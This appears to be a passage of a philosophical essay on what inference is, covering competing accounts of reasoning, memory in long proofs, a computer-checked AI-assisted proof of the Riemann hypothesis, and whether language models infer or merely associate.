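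This content makes Neta's judgment more than an opinion about evidence. Someone could judge that the alibi proves innocence without judging why she believes in that innocence. To judge that her belief in the alibi doxastically justifies her belief in innocence, she has to regard her belief in innocence as based on her belief in the alibi. If the inference is this judgment, its content can also conflict with other judgments, which is what Hlobil was looking for, and the horoscope reader who thinks her own inference is bad contradicts herself.

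But people can be wrong about why they believe something, so the judgment alone doesn't seem to guarantee that the conclusion rests on the premises. In later work on basing, Neta addresses this difficulty by having the thought refer to the instance of basing that it brings about. Valaris notes that this demands more of the reasoner than his own view does, since on his view a belief of the form "Q, given P" may be enough.

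Koziolek also describes inferring as the act of coming to believe one thing on the basis of others, but he explains this act through knowledge. His account is disjunctive, meaning that it explains successful and unsuccessful cases separately, without looking for an ingredient common to both. The successful case is rational causation, which can produce knowledge. The unsuccessful case is deviant causation that the person mistakes for rational causation. Koziolek calls his approach "knowledge-first" because it uses knowledge to explain the difference between inferring and merely being caused to believe, whereas most theories of knowledge try to explain knowledge in terms of belief and other ingredients. His account still contains a causal link between separate beliefs, so it largely keeps the idea of a transition and changes how to specify a good one.

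### Seeing that something must be so

In *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, Marcus places the taking in the reasoner's understanding of her premises. He begins with contradictions. Anyone who understands "it is raining and it is not raining" well enough to believe it also understands that it can't be true, so nobody can believe it. People can still hold contradictory beliefs separately, like a professor who broods over her children's school being closed for the day but keeps packing their school bags. Marcus claims that she can't hold both beliefs in mind together. She doesn't need a third belief that they are incompatible, because understanding them is enough.

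Marcus explains inference in the same way. Someone who understands "if it rained, the streets are wet" understands that if the conditional is true and it did rain, the streets must be wet. Because she understands this, when she has both premises in mind she must either believe the conclusion or give up a premise. Carroll's regress doesn't start, because her grasp of the premises already includes her grasp of how they connect to the conclusion. Marcus thinks Valaris lets the regress back in by treating the belief that the conclusion follows as an addition to believing the premises.

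In an example adapted from Chudnoff, a cone and a cylinder have the same base and height. Anyone who knows what cones and cylinders are can see that the cylinder encloses more, but it takes some geometry to see that it encloses exactly three times as much. A novice who accepts this ratio on a mathematician's word is in the same position as Hardy with Ramanujan. The mathematician infers it from the shapes alone because she understands cones and cylinders more fully than the novice does.

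Marcus also argues that no weaker account of inference is enough. In his example, a demon gives someone perfectly logical dispositions, but she might still have no view about how her beliefs are connected. He concludes that endorsing the connection and being moved by it must be the same act. A defender of the competence view could reply that once a disposition has become part of how she thinks, it is hers, wherever it came from.

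Valaris mentions, for another purpose, a case that is a problem for Marcus. Before the 2016 election, someone might have believed that a Democrat would win, and that if a Democrat won, then if Hillary Clinton didn't win, Bernie Sanders would. She might still not have believed that if Clinton didn't win, Sanders would, because she might have expected a Republican to win in that case. She seems to understand "if" fully and to have both premises in mind, but she doesn't accept the conclusion modus ponens gives. Marcus says that his main point doesn't depend on modus ponens, so he could restrict his claim to simpler conditionals. He would then have to say which inferences are part of understanding a premise, and his account depends on there being an answer.

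### Whether an inference can take time

If inferring is a single act of judgment or understanding, it may not be something that unfolds. Kietzmann (2021), in *Inference Is Not a Process*, argues for this directly:

1. Processes take time.
2. Inferences cannot take time.
3. So inferences are not processes.

He regards both premises as conceptual truths, not discoveries about the brain. The first is easy to accept. Baking a cake, for example, has earlier and later stages, and the baker can stop halfway.

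The second premise needs more defence. Suppose that drawing a conclusion took five seconds. After two seconds, the thinker would have begun to infer but not finished. If she doesn't yet see the conclusion as following from her premises, she seems only to be thinking about them, and if she does, she seems to have drawn it already. Neither description allows for her being partway through an inference.

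Kietzmann considers an apparent counterexample in which someone adds up a week's receipts. She adds Tuesday's $83.90 to Monday's $429.24, then adds Wednesday's $638.19, and so on until she reaches $1,943.74. By then she may have forgotten Monday's figure. She seems to have inferred the total from all the daily figures over several minutes, without ever having them in mind together. Kietzmann replies that this was a series of inferences, each to a new subtotal, and that she had in mind everything she needed for each one when she made it.

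Peter Geach had defended a similar view of judgment. William James held that when someone thinks the pack of cards is on the table, different parts of the thought become prominent one after another, much as the words do. Geach denied this and called a judgment a "non-successive unity". As *On the Processuality of Thought* explains, he concluded that one thought cannot gradually turn into the next. A person can spend half an hour thinking about a problem, break off and resume later, but the judgments and inferences she makes in that time have no duration of their own.

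Geach's claim supports Kietzmann's only if an inference is a single judgment. McGinn, in *Thought and Time*, agrees that nobody assembles a conjunctive thought piece by piece, but he thinks that arranging thoughts into an argument takes time. He denies that people have the premises and conclusion in mind at the same time. Geach also held a stronger view than Kietzmann needs, that it is impossible in principle to assign an individual thought a position in physical time. If he is right, an inference is neither a process nor an event at a definite instant.

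Slow deduction is a good test of whether inference is a single judgment. In a well-known puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Many people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Someone can keep all the facts in mind for several minutes before seeing the answer.

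Kietzmann can say that she spends those minutes looking for an inference, as someone might spend an hour looking for her keys even though finding them takes no time. He notes that Ian Rumfitt and Valaris draw a related distinction. For them, deducing is tracing the logical connections among propositions, which takes time and can be done at will. Inferring is adopting an attitude because it follows from others, which takes no time and can't be done at will. On this view, solving the puzzle takes minutes because the deducing takes time.

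That is a reasonable account of the puzzle, but it makes single-judgment views look incomplete. The solver first supposes that Anne is married and draws a consequence, and then supposes the opposite. She accepts neither supposition, nor does she accept outright that Anne is a married person looking at George. Wright objects to treating inference as judgment on similar grounds. In a reductio, people assume something in order to refute it, and they make inferences along the way without judging the conclusions to be true. Valaris sets such reasoning aside as unlikely to raise new issues. His later account can handle it naturally, since a person can rule out possibilities in which the supposition is true and its consequence false without believing either. She then judges that the consequence follows from the supposition. The problem is harder for Neta, because the solver has no belief in the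 conclusion that she could judge to be justified.

In *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events*, Salto (2025) takes the opposite view of inference. He compares an argument to the code of a computer program and an inference to one run of that program, which uses time and energy and leaves physical traces. He leaves it to experiments to determine whether anything in the brain carries out logical deductions in this sense. Kietzmann could accept that the brain needs time to produce an inference, just as a runner needs time to win a race although winning itself takes none.

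The comparison with winning also shows that the argument proves little against transition views, since a transition can be instantaneous. A traveller can cross from one country to another in an instant, and in Dietrich and Staras's model, the change from a set of attitudes to a larger one has no duration. If Kietzmann is right, reasoning isn't a process, but it may still be a transition, and we would still need to explain what links its two ends.

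### Mistakes, uncertain conclusions and forgotten premises

Valaris and Neta can treat a fallacy as a false judgment. The person who finds no beer left and concludes that Jane had one believes that this follows, but it doesn't. She has still made an inference, and the error in it is her false belief. This is more complicated for Neta, because the person's judgment must be right that her conclusion rests on her premises but wrong that they justify it.

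Marcus says that in bad cases the reasoner may have only an illusion of understanding. But if an illusion can make it seem to her that Jane must have had a beer, and so lead her to believe it, then that seeming appears to be enough for inference. Genuine understanding would explain why some inferences give knowledge, but not why the good and bad cases are both inferences.

Koziolek's treatment of bad inferences has the odd result that a simple creature could infer well but not badly. Buckner's lioness makes a bad inference when she attacks a giraffe on sand slightly too thin to trap it. On Koziolek's account, this requires her to have a mistaken belief about what rationally caused her conclusion. Her good inferences require no such belief, and it is hard to attribute one to a lioness.

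Some of these views fit inductive conclusions, which go beyond what the premises guarantee, better than others do. In an example from Valaris, Raji sees Bob leave an exam looking happy and infers that he did well. She can't rule out that he did badly and is happy anyway, but she may be entitled to ignore this possibility as far-fetched. In all the possibilities she takes seriously where Bob looks happy, he did well.

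Inductive inferences are also open to what Neta calls side defeat. In an example from Valaris, Fred sees lights on in Nadia's house and infers that she is home, but then learns that her family is staying with her. Valaris says Fred should now be less confident because he can no longer rationally take the lights to support his conclusion.

Marcus has to find a necessity in induction. He suggests that people first infer the best explanation of their evidence, for instance that the sun rises every day, and then deduce that it will rise next Tuesday. In the first step they disregard bizarre alternatives, so it seems to them that the explanation must be true. This fits how people talk, since Raji might well say "He must have done well". It fits Fred less well if he concludes that Nadia is at home while admitting that she may have left the lights on. Marcus could say that Fred then concludes only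 that she is probably at home. Marcus leaves a full account of this kind of necessity for later. Neta and Koziolek need no special treatment of induction, because inconclusive evidence can justify a belief and give knowledge.

The accounts divide differently over forgotten premises. Suppose someone concluded from an alibi years ago that her friend was innocent, and has since forgotten the alibi but not the conclusion. Valaris can't say that she now believes the conclusion by reasoning from the alibi, since she no longer has any belief about it. He also has to explain why her belief survives if it once consisted in her believing the alibi and what followed from it, since a killing that consists in a shooting can't exist without the shooting. Presumably the belief becomes a separate state that memory preserves.

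Marcus's account works well as long as she remembers. Understanding lasts, so it can explain why she still bases the belief on the alibi without repeating the inference. Once she forgets, understanding can't explain this, and she too would need memory to keep the belief justified. Koziolek's account is simplest here because it concerns how she came to hold the belief, which forgetting doesn't change.

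### Simple thinkers and idle beliefs

Someone who thinks that toddlers infer will object that these views require too much of them. Neta's requires the most, since a toddler who says "Dada!" at the sound of the door would have to judge that one of her beliefs justifies another. Valaris limits his claims to explicit reasoning and allows that a disposition to form beliefs about one's reasons may be enough. His later "Q, given P" doesn't require her to think about her own mind. Marcus attributes infinitely many beliefs to anyone who understands a conditional, but he compares them to the beliefs that 6 is greater than 1, that 7 is, and so on, which nobody has to run through or store separately. These replies make the views less demanding, but they also bring them closer to the unreflective kind of taking that Melis attributes to animals, and a suitable disposition might provide that.

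A related complaint is that these views describe a person who has already reasoned without explaining how she came to do so. Valaris relies on an unexplained competence to bring Mary to her conclusion, and Marcus relies on premises coming together in the mind. They could reply that an account of what inferring is doesn't have to explain what makes it happen, just as a definition of winning a race doesn't explain how the runner got ahead. Jenkins (2018) focuses on the occurrence itself, identifying an inference with the conscious act of accepting what one infers, but we still need an explanation of what makes that act a response to the premises.

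When someone asks the loyal friend about the alibi, she believes it, believes that innocence follows from it, and is paying attention. On Valaris's account, believing these things amounts to believing that her friend is innocent by reasoning from the alibi. But she already believed this out of loyalty, and the alibi seems to have changed nothing. Valaris could say that she now believes it on two grounds, which is plausible if the alibi would sustain her belief without her loyalty. If it wouldn't, he could say that her belief merely accompanies her beliefs about the alibi and doesn't consist in them. He would then need to explain when one belief consists in others, which is no easier than explaining when one belief causes another in the right way.

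Neta's account does better at first, because the friend can admit that the alibi proves innocence without judging that her own belief rests on it. But she might deceive herself and sincerely judge that her belief rests on the alibi. If that judgment is enough for an inference, she has made one, although loyalty still sustains the belief. If it isn't enough, something other than the judgment determines what her belief rests on.

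## Arguments of many steps

The man in the rain case can keep both his premises in mind while he concludes that the streets are wet, but nobody can keep every step of a hundred-line proof in mind at once. By the end, a reader has stopped thinking about the beginning and may no longer remember how it led to line fifty. If Kietzmann is right about the week's receipts, a long proof is a series of separate inferences, and something has to carry the earlier results forward to the later ones.

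### Running through the chain

René Descartes took up this problem in his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. He distinguished intuition, in which an attentive mind sees at once that something is so, from deduction, in which it infers a truth from others. He compared a long deduction to a chain too long to take in at a glance. Someone knows that the last link is connected with the first because she has followed the chain and remembers that each link was joined to the next, so the certainty of deduction depends on memory.

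Descartes thought memory was weak, and in Rule VII he offers a remedy. Suppose someone has worked out how the magnitude A is related to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E, but doesn't yet see how A is related to E. He advises her to run through the relations repeatedly, without a break, until she leaves almost nothing to memory and seems to see the whole at once. Rule XI adds that "deduction" can mean either the movement of thought or its result. A completed deduction can be grasped in a single intuition if it is simple, but a complicated one still depends on memory.

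This comes close to turning a transition into a single judgment. Gaukroger reports in *Descartes' Conception of Inference* that Ian Hacking read the advice as implying that deduction has no real role in knowledge, and compared Descartes with G. H. Hardy, who called proofs "gas". On that reading, the steps only help someone to see the conclusion. But at the end she seems to see the whole series, including how A is connected with E through the others. The steps are still her grounds, and she has only become quicker at going through them.

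In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, David Hume argued that checking a proof could never make it certain, because the rules of mathematics are infallible but the people who apply them are not. Every result therefore needs a second judgment about how often such reasoning has gone wrong, and "all knowledge degenerates into probability". The probability is lower for more intricate questions. He observed that a mathematician trusts a new proof more each time he goes over it, and more still when his friends approve of it.

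Small risks of error add up over many steps. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, a ten-step proof has a 99% chance of containing none, and a thousand-step proof has about a 37% chance.

Hume concluded that even the simplest addition, like a long proof, is only probable. He argued that a long sum consists of simple additions, so if each of these were certain, the total would be certain too. Nobody thinks the total is certain. *Hume's Pivotal Argument* points out that his conclusion is disputable, because some judgments seem self-evident. Hume's point about long proofs is harder to dispute, but it doesn't settle what their conclusions rest on. A person who knows she makes slips has a reason to check her work, but it doesn't follow that "I seldom make slips" is a premise of her proof.

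### What memory carries forward

According to *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?*, Roderick Chisholm held that someone who relies on memory during a long proof is using claims about what she remembers as premises. He thought she may know the conclusion, but not a priori (without sense experience contributing to her justification).

Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) begins with Descartes's chain but reaches the opposite conclusion. In passages quoted in Christensen and Kornblith's *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), Burge says that memory normally supplies the reasoner's earlier results, not claims about her past. It preserves them "together with their judgmental force", so she still accepts them and can use them. If reasoning needed premises about memory merely because the reasoner might forget, all reasoning would need them, because all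 reasoning takes time. Achilles made a similar mistake when he filled his notebook with premises. Burge allows that a reasoner needs premises about her memory if she has special reason to doubt it.

Burge denies that people must be able to cite their reasons, a requirement that would make his view hard to accept. *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his essays, describes his distinction between justification, which a person has when she can cite good reasons, and entitlement, which she can have without being able to cite any. *Can A Priori Justified Belief Be Extended Through Deduction?* shows that without something like entitlement, a person would need access to the whole proof, so a long proof would never justify its conclusion, and a short one would stop doing so once she forgot it. She could not replace the proof with the statement that if the axioms are true, so is the conclusion,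 because she would need the same proof to justify that statement.

Christensen and Kornblith object with the example of Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not how she learned it. She may have proved it, or another student may have told her. If preservative memory is enough to make her belief a priori, her belief that George Washington was president is a priori too, since she holds it in the same way. If whether her belief is a priori depends on how she learned the theorem, two people with the same present beliefs, memories and abilities could differ in whether they are justified a priori. Christensen and Kornblith admit that this argument is not decisive. Burge can accept that the past matters, but he then has to allow that a belief can rest on grounds the believer cannot now access.

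They also object that memory does more than store things, because what people remember depends partly on how it fits with their other beliefs. Sophie and Sam both remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both had good reasons to believe this when they learned it but have since forgotten them. Sophie still remembers it only because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings, and Sam only because it fits with a crackpot's book, which claims that the Vikings invented the light bulb but makes no claim about Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not, so the beliefs that help someone retain a memory affect whether it justifies anything.

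The case is less damaging than it looks. Christensen and Kornblith themselves acknowledge that if Sam discovered that the book was nonsense, he would have no new reason to doubt that the Vikings came first. So by the test that separated hearing thunder from tripping over, his beliefs about light bulbs help explain why he still has the memory but are not his grounds for it. *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* defends Burge more directly by proposing a mechanism, "anaphoric thinking", through which memory could preserve a content. The name comes from the way a word such as "it" refers back to something mentioned earlier.

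### Four lines and a forgotten proof

Suppose that a student writes the first two of these lines on Monday and adds the others on Friday:

1. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1, where k is a whole number.
2. So the square of every odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.
3. 357 is odd.
4. So 357² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8.

On Monday she gets from line 1 to line 2 by algebra:

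> (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 4k(k + 1) + 1

The square of an odd number 2k + 1 is 4k(k + 1) + 1. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8. By Friday she has forgotten this proof and remembers only line 2, that the square of any odd number is one more than a multiple of 8. She notices that 357 is odd and concludes line 4, that 357² is one more than a multiple of 8. She is correct, since 357² is 127,449, or 8 × 15,931 + 1.

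On a transition view, she made one transition on Monday and another on Friday. The grounds of line 4 are lines 2 and 3, because she moved from those beliefs to line 4. Transition views differ over whether line 2 still has grounds of its own. If a ground must help to sustain a belief, the algebra is no longer a ground for line 2, because it no longer has any effect in her mind. If it is enough that she originally formed the belief by reasoning from line 1, line 2 still rests on line 1.

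On a single-judgment view, she judges on Friday that line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3, and those two lines are again its grounds. She has never judged that it follows from lines 1 and 3, and she couldn't see that now without finding the algebra again. If she had been thinking about 357 on Monday, she might have used Descartes's method to take in all four lines together. She wasn't, so a defender of this view has to appeal to memory, as with the forgotten alibi, to explain why she may still rely on line 2.

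Burge can agree that lines 2 and 3 are her immediate grounds for line 4. But on his view line 2 keeps its justification from the algebra, so line 4 ultimately rests on line 1, the algebra and line 3. Chisholm would add a fifth line, such as "I remember proving line 2", which Burge does not count among the grounds for line 4.

Suppose a friend now tells her, wrongly but credibly, that there was a mistake in Monday's algebra. Unless she has other evidence, she loses her justification for line 4, even though she can't remember the step. This suggests the algebra is still among her grounds, as Burge's view implies. Chisholm could reply that the news only discredits her memory of having proved line 2. So the case doesn't refute him, but it counts against anyone who says that only what she has in mind on Friday matters.

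### What a written line can do

Line 2 of the student's page from Monday records an inference she made. If she rereads the algebra on Friday and sees again why it works, the page prompts a new inference. A classmate has copied the page without following it, just to have something to hand in. His lines take the place of an inference he never made, even though his page matches hers word for word and the proof is valid.

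Christensen and Kornblith contrast two cases that help separate these uses. A person who uses a diagram to see why Pythagoras's theorem is true keeps her justification even if she learns that she hallucinated the diagram. Ben, who believes there is a stop sign on the corner because Mary told him, loses his justification if he learns that he hallucinated her remark. Likewise, if the page prompts the student to see why line 2 is true, it wouldn't matter if she had only dreamed the page, but it would matter a great deal if she merely trusts the page as a record of having proved line 2. The classmate is at best in Ben's position, since he has only another person's word for line 2.

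Descartes thought that memorizing other people's proofs doesn't make someone a mathematician if they can't solve new problems. A teacher could therefore find out more than the two pages show by asking both pupils for the remainder when the fourth power of an odd number is divided by 16. Someone who understands the proof has a good chance of writing the square as 8m + 1, squaring it to get 16m(4m + 1) + 1, and answering 1. But this tests what the pupils can do now. The student might fail on Friday even though she reasoned on Monday, and the classmate might have worked out the proof since he copied it.

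Salto distinguishes between instantiating an argument, which means having its form, and executing it, which takes a process that carries out the deduction. Both pages instantiate the same argument, but only the student's thinking on Monday executed it. Salto adds that people learn Gauss's arguments, not his inferential processes.

His main example comes from research on the brain's electrical activity. When people hear "If you are my grandmother, you are older than me", their brains anticipate both "you are my grandmother" and "you are older than me". Together with the original sentence, these contents have the form of modus ponens. But nobody has deduced anything, because the anticipation occurs whether or not anyone then asserts that the listener is the grandmother. A sequence with the right form is therefore weak evidence of a deduction, even when it occurs in a brain. The same caution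 applies to the steps that language models display, whose role researchers have investigated by experiment.

Executing an argument in Salto's sense also doesn't meet Boghossian's standard for reasoning, since it can happen without anyone who could be held responsible for the deduction.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

The student could recover her proof in a minute, but some theorems have proofs that nobody could go through in a lifetime. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976, and they wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer. The proof has more than a thousand subcases that, according to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, people could not in practice construct without running programs.

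The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see for themselves that it works. With this proof, they had to trust that the computer had worked properly, which is an empirical matter, so he concluded that they knew the theorem partly through something like an experiment.

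Tymoczko seems right that people don't know the theorem a priori, though this doesn't make the proof any less valid. One could object by extending Burge's account of memory to computers. Burge himself extends it to testimony, holding that hearing someone's words can pass a content from one mind to another much as memory passes it from one time to another, and perhaps a computer can pass on a result in the same way. But Christensen and Kornblith compare being told the time with reading it from a clock, and it would be strange to call a belief based on a clock a priori. A computer's report that a proof is correct seems at least as much like a clock reading as like a colleague's word.

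The problem is now much larger. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper in ordinary language came with it, and that Alpöge guessed most of the material was unnecessary. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours every day, would take about sixteen years.

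Verifying the proof took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains why they certified the proof as correct. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separately written program also checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors. Hume's mathematician gained confidence from his friends' approval in much the same way, but these programs don't get tired partway through a long proof.

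Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from AI models, but its second version still derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks. Reading it at the same rate would take less than a month, though nobody could hold it all in mind.

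De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, because it then gives them a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They are right that almost everyone who now believes the hypothesis does so because the checkers accepted the proof, much as Hardy would have relied on Ramanujan's word. That doesn't make the hypothesis unproved, since the checkers establish that every line of the proof follows from axioms and earlier lines by Lean's rules. But they would have accepted the same 17 million lines from a copyist who understood none of them, so their acceptance doesn't show whether Alpöge, Claude or the two of them together ever reasoned from the axioms to the conclusion.

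## Do language models infer or only associate?

Some philosophers would deny that Claude reasoned, however good the proof, because they hold that language models don't think at all. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue for this view about the chatbot ChatGPT:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

By "rational" they mean that in most of a thinker's inferences, the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. They accept that people make systematic mistakes. But if none of an entity's beliefs ever supported another, they say, it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is a thinker who always fails.

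The claim that ChatGPT would not be rational is based on how it learned. Stoljar and Zhang hold that, because it learned from text, any premises it has are about patterns among words, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are". If it drew conclusions about fruit from such premises, it would be confusing words with things, like a child who thinks a caterpillar is bigger than a whale because "caterpillar" is the longer word. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

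### Words and what they are about

Facts about words can be evidence about things. Someone who found that thousands of cookery books follow "ripe bananas are" with "yellow" would have good reason to believe that ripe bananas are yellow. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that this person also believes the books' writers had seen bananas and were mostly telling the truth, and that her conclusion relies on this belief. A system whose premises were all about words would not have that belief.

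A model's premises may not have to be about words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the internal states of language models meet the main conditions philosophers set for representing the world. For example, the relations among these states mirror relations among the things they represent, and training selected the states for the information they carry.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with the board game Othello, which Millière and Buckner describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves, and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal values. When they changed the values for one square, the network chose moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using a record of the board. Later work suggested that it kept this record using many local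 rules of thumb, some of which conflicted. An Othello position also follows strictly from the moves, whereas the colour of bananas doesn't follow from what people write about them. The experiment shows that training on symbols can produce states about something other than symbols, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT has such states about fruit.

The argument also depends on what kind of rationality thinkers must have. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider norms of coherence, which require beliefs to fit together. If thinkers need only be coherent, a system could meet that requirement even if all its beliefs were about words.

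### Thinking without being rational

Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the claim that ChatGPT must be rational if it thinks. An irrational being makes incorrect inferences, but they draw on several theories to argue that these are still inferences. Inferring is thinking, so even a thoroughly irrational ChatGPT would be thinking.

This doesn't quite answer Stoljar and Zhang. A chess player who makes one illegal move is still playing chess, but someone who has never made a legal move probably isn't. Similarly, each bad inference can still be an inference even if a thinker's inferences couldn't all be bad. Still, Stoljar and Zhang say only that it would be "better" not to count such a case as thinking, and Gottlieb and colleagues can fairly ask why.

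More interestingly, Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that a thinker might be neither rational nor irrational. If "salt" makes someone think of "pepper", they have made no mistake, because nothing in that step could be correct or incorrect. Gottlieb and colleagues call such thinking arational, and conclude that language models, if they think, probably think only in this way. They assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states about the world. They distinguish their conclusion from the trivial point that a neural network consists of weighted connections, since such a network might still make inferences.

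### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues use the test Mandelbaum applied to lutefisk to tell inference from association. A transition between thoughts is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can change it directly. The change must be direct because brain damage, for instance, can interrupt any transition. Gottlieb and colleagues then examine four ways people change what a trained model does.

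Developers can continue a model's pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A model that had seen only Noam Chomsky's grammatical but nonsensical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it would gradually stop doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction, as when a dog stops responding to a bell that is no longer followed by food.

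Developers can also fine-tune the model, for example by having people score its responses. A model that has learned from internet forums might reply "that's a stupid question". Low scores make this reply less likely, and Gottlieb and colleagues treat these scores as a negative valence and the process as counterconditioning. The process is perhaps closer to Edward Thorndike's experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which cats learned to lift a lever because it opened the door of their box. That is also conditioning, so the difference matters little to the argument.

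The third method is to adjust a setting such as temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Gottlieb and colleagues say that changing such a setting doesn't act directly on any particular transition. They compare it to implanting electrodes that make someone think of food whenever she tries to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt her mathematics whether she had been inferring or associating.

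That leaves chatting, which looks most like giving a model reasons. A user might write that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and ask what goes with 4. Models answer 9, apparently because they have picked up the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association, but they deny that chatting changes a model by giving it reasons. Their argument depends on what a model can believe.

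Developers normally fix a model's weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, once training is over. Any lasting change to the weights then comes from more training, which Gottlieb and colleagues count as conditioning. This is a problem for the test because it would classify the transitions of almost any such network as associative, whatever the network had learned to do.

In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner also describe, a network learned to trace values through simple computer programs. Given a = 7, b = a and c = b, it had to work out that c is 7. It first relied on shortcuts tied to particular content, but later learned a method that worked with any names and values. Only more training could permanently change this method, so the test counts it as associative. Yet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe association as blind to logical form. In someone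 who associates cows with milk, the thought "that is not a brown cow" brings milk to mind just as "that is a brown cow" does. The network's method for following a chain of assignments isn't blind in this way.

Inference, like association, can resist reasons. The logician who rejects modus ponens thinks she has excellent reasons to stop using it, but she keeps using it. Conditioning also need not produce an association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home. She may come to associate his arrival with dinner, or she may learn that if he is home, dinner will come soon, and she could reason from that.

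### Can a chat message become a belief?

Suppose a model answers that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, and a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. That fact is a good reason to change the answer, but according to Gottlieb and colleagues, it can be the model's own reason only if the model believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which a chat message does not change. On their view, the model therefore cannot come to believe what the user told it, so this cannot be its reason for changing the answer.

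They also consider the less demanding idea that a message gives the model reasons by directing its attention. They reply with Siegel's view that attention can be rationally assessed only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. We would therefore have to know whether the model infers before we could know whether its attention is of this kind.

The claim about weights is doubtful. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs, and a passing judgment needn't leave a lasting trace. Someone who can no longer form new long-term memories may hear that the bakery is shut and go home because of it, even though she has forgotten the news an hour later. The counterpart in a model would be the values the network computes as it processes a conversation, which depend on the text as well as the weights.

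Gottlieb and colleagues' conclusion also seems to depend on what the thinker is. They mention the difference between a model and the many copies of it that run at once, and hope that it doesn't matter. But every conversation uses the same weights, so if the thinker is whatever the conversations share, it can't believe anything that comes up in only one of them. If each conversation has its own thinker, that thinker could believe what comes up there.

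A model doesn't necessarily believe whatever appears in its conversation. If a user writes that Baltimore is in Texas, a model may reply that it is in Maryland. To count as believing this correction, the model would have to use it across a range of questions, such as naming the governor of Baltimore's state and planning a drive to the city. Millière and Buckner note that models' answers can vary with the wording of a prompt, which counts against their having stable beliefs. The same worry applies to beliefs stored in the weights.

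People also reason from things they don't believe. Someone can suppose that Jane had a beer and infer that Jeremy will be upset. Even if a model could never believe a chat message, it might suppose that the message is true and infer something from it, and frozen weights would not prevent this.

The demand that reasons should change a model's transitions also needs care, because new information can change a premise without changing the transition from it. When the man in the rain case learns that he heard a sprinkler, he stops believing that it rained, but he is still disposed to go from rain to wet streets. A model's answer changes in the same way when a user corrects a premise in a conversation.

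Gottlieb and colleagues would do better with an example in which the step itself changes. If the man learns that the council has put a glass roof over the street, he will no longer conclude from rain that the street is wet, and he will probably remember this next week. A model told about the roof may draw the right conclusion for the rest of the conversation but answer "wet" in a new one. The change in the model is then shorter-lived, but it could still have been a response to a reason.

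### Premises that the model writes

In all four methods, someone else acts on the model, and none of them covers the intermediate steps that a model writes for itself. Suppose a user asks a model to add receipts of $429.24, $83.90 and $638.19. It writes that the first two come to $513.14, and then that all three come to $1,151.33. The user did not supply the $513.14, but once the model has written it, the network can use it to compute the total without any change to its weights.

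The model can use its subtotal as Kietzmann's bookkeeper uses hers. She may have forgotten Monday's figure by the time she reaches Wednesday's. If we say that she infers the new total from the subtotal and the next receipt, we need a reason to say that the model doesn't. The subtotal's absence from the model's weights is a weak reason, because the bookkeeper may also forget her subtotal after using it.

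Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that each line merely triggers the next through a fixed link. But the links cannot all be between particular sums and particular answers. There are ten billion ordered pairs of amounts under $1,000, and most of them cannot have appeared in the training data, so a model that adds reliably must have learned something more general, though this may be a collection of methods for different cases. If the user then points out that the second receipt was for $93.90, the model can replace the subtotal with $523.14 and the total with $1,161.33. Someone who calculated the total from the subtotal would make the same changes, but a model could also calculate each total directly from the receipts and display the subtotal without using it.

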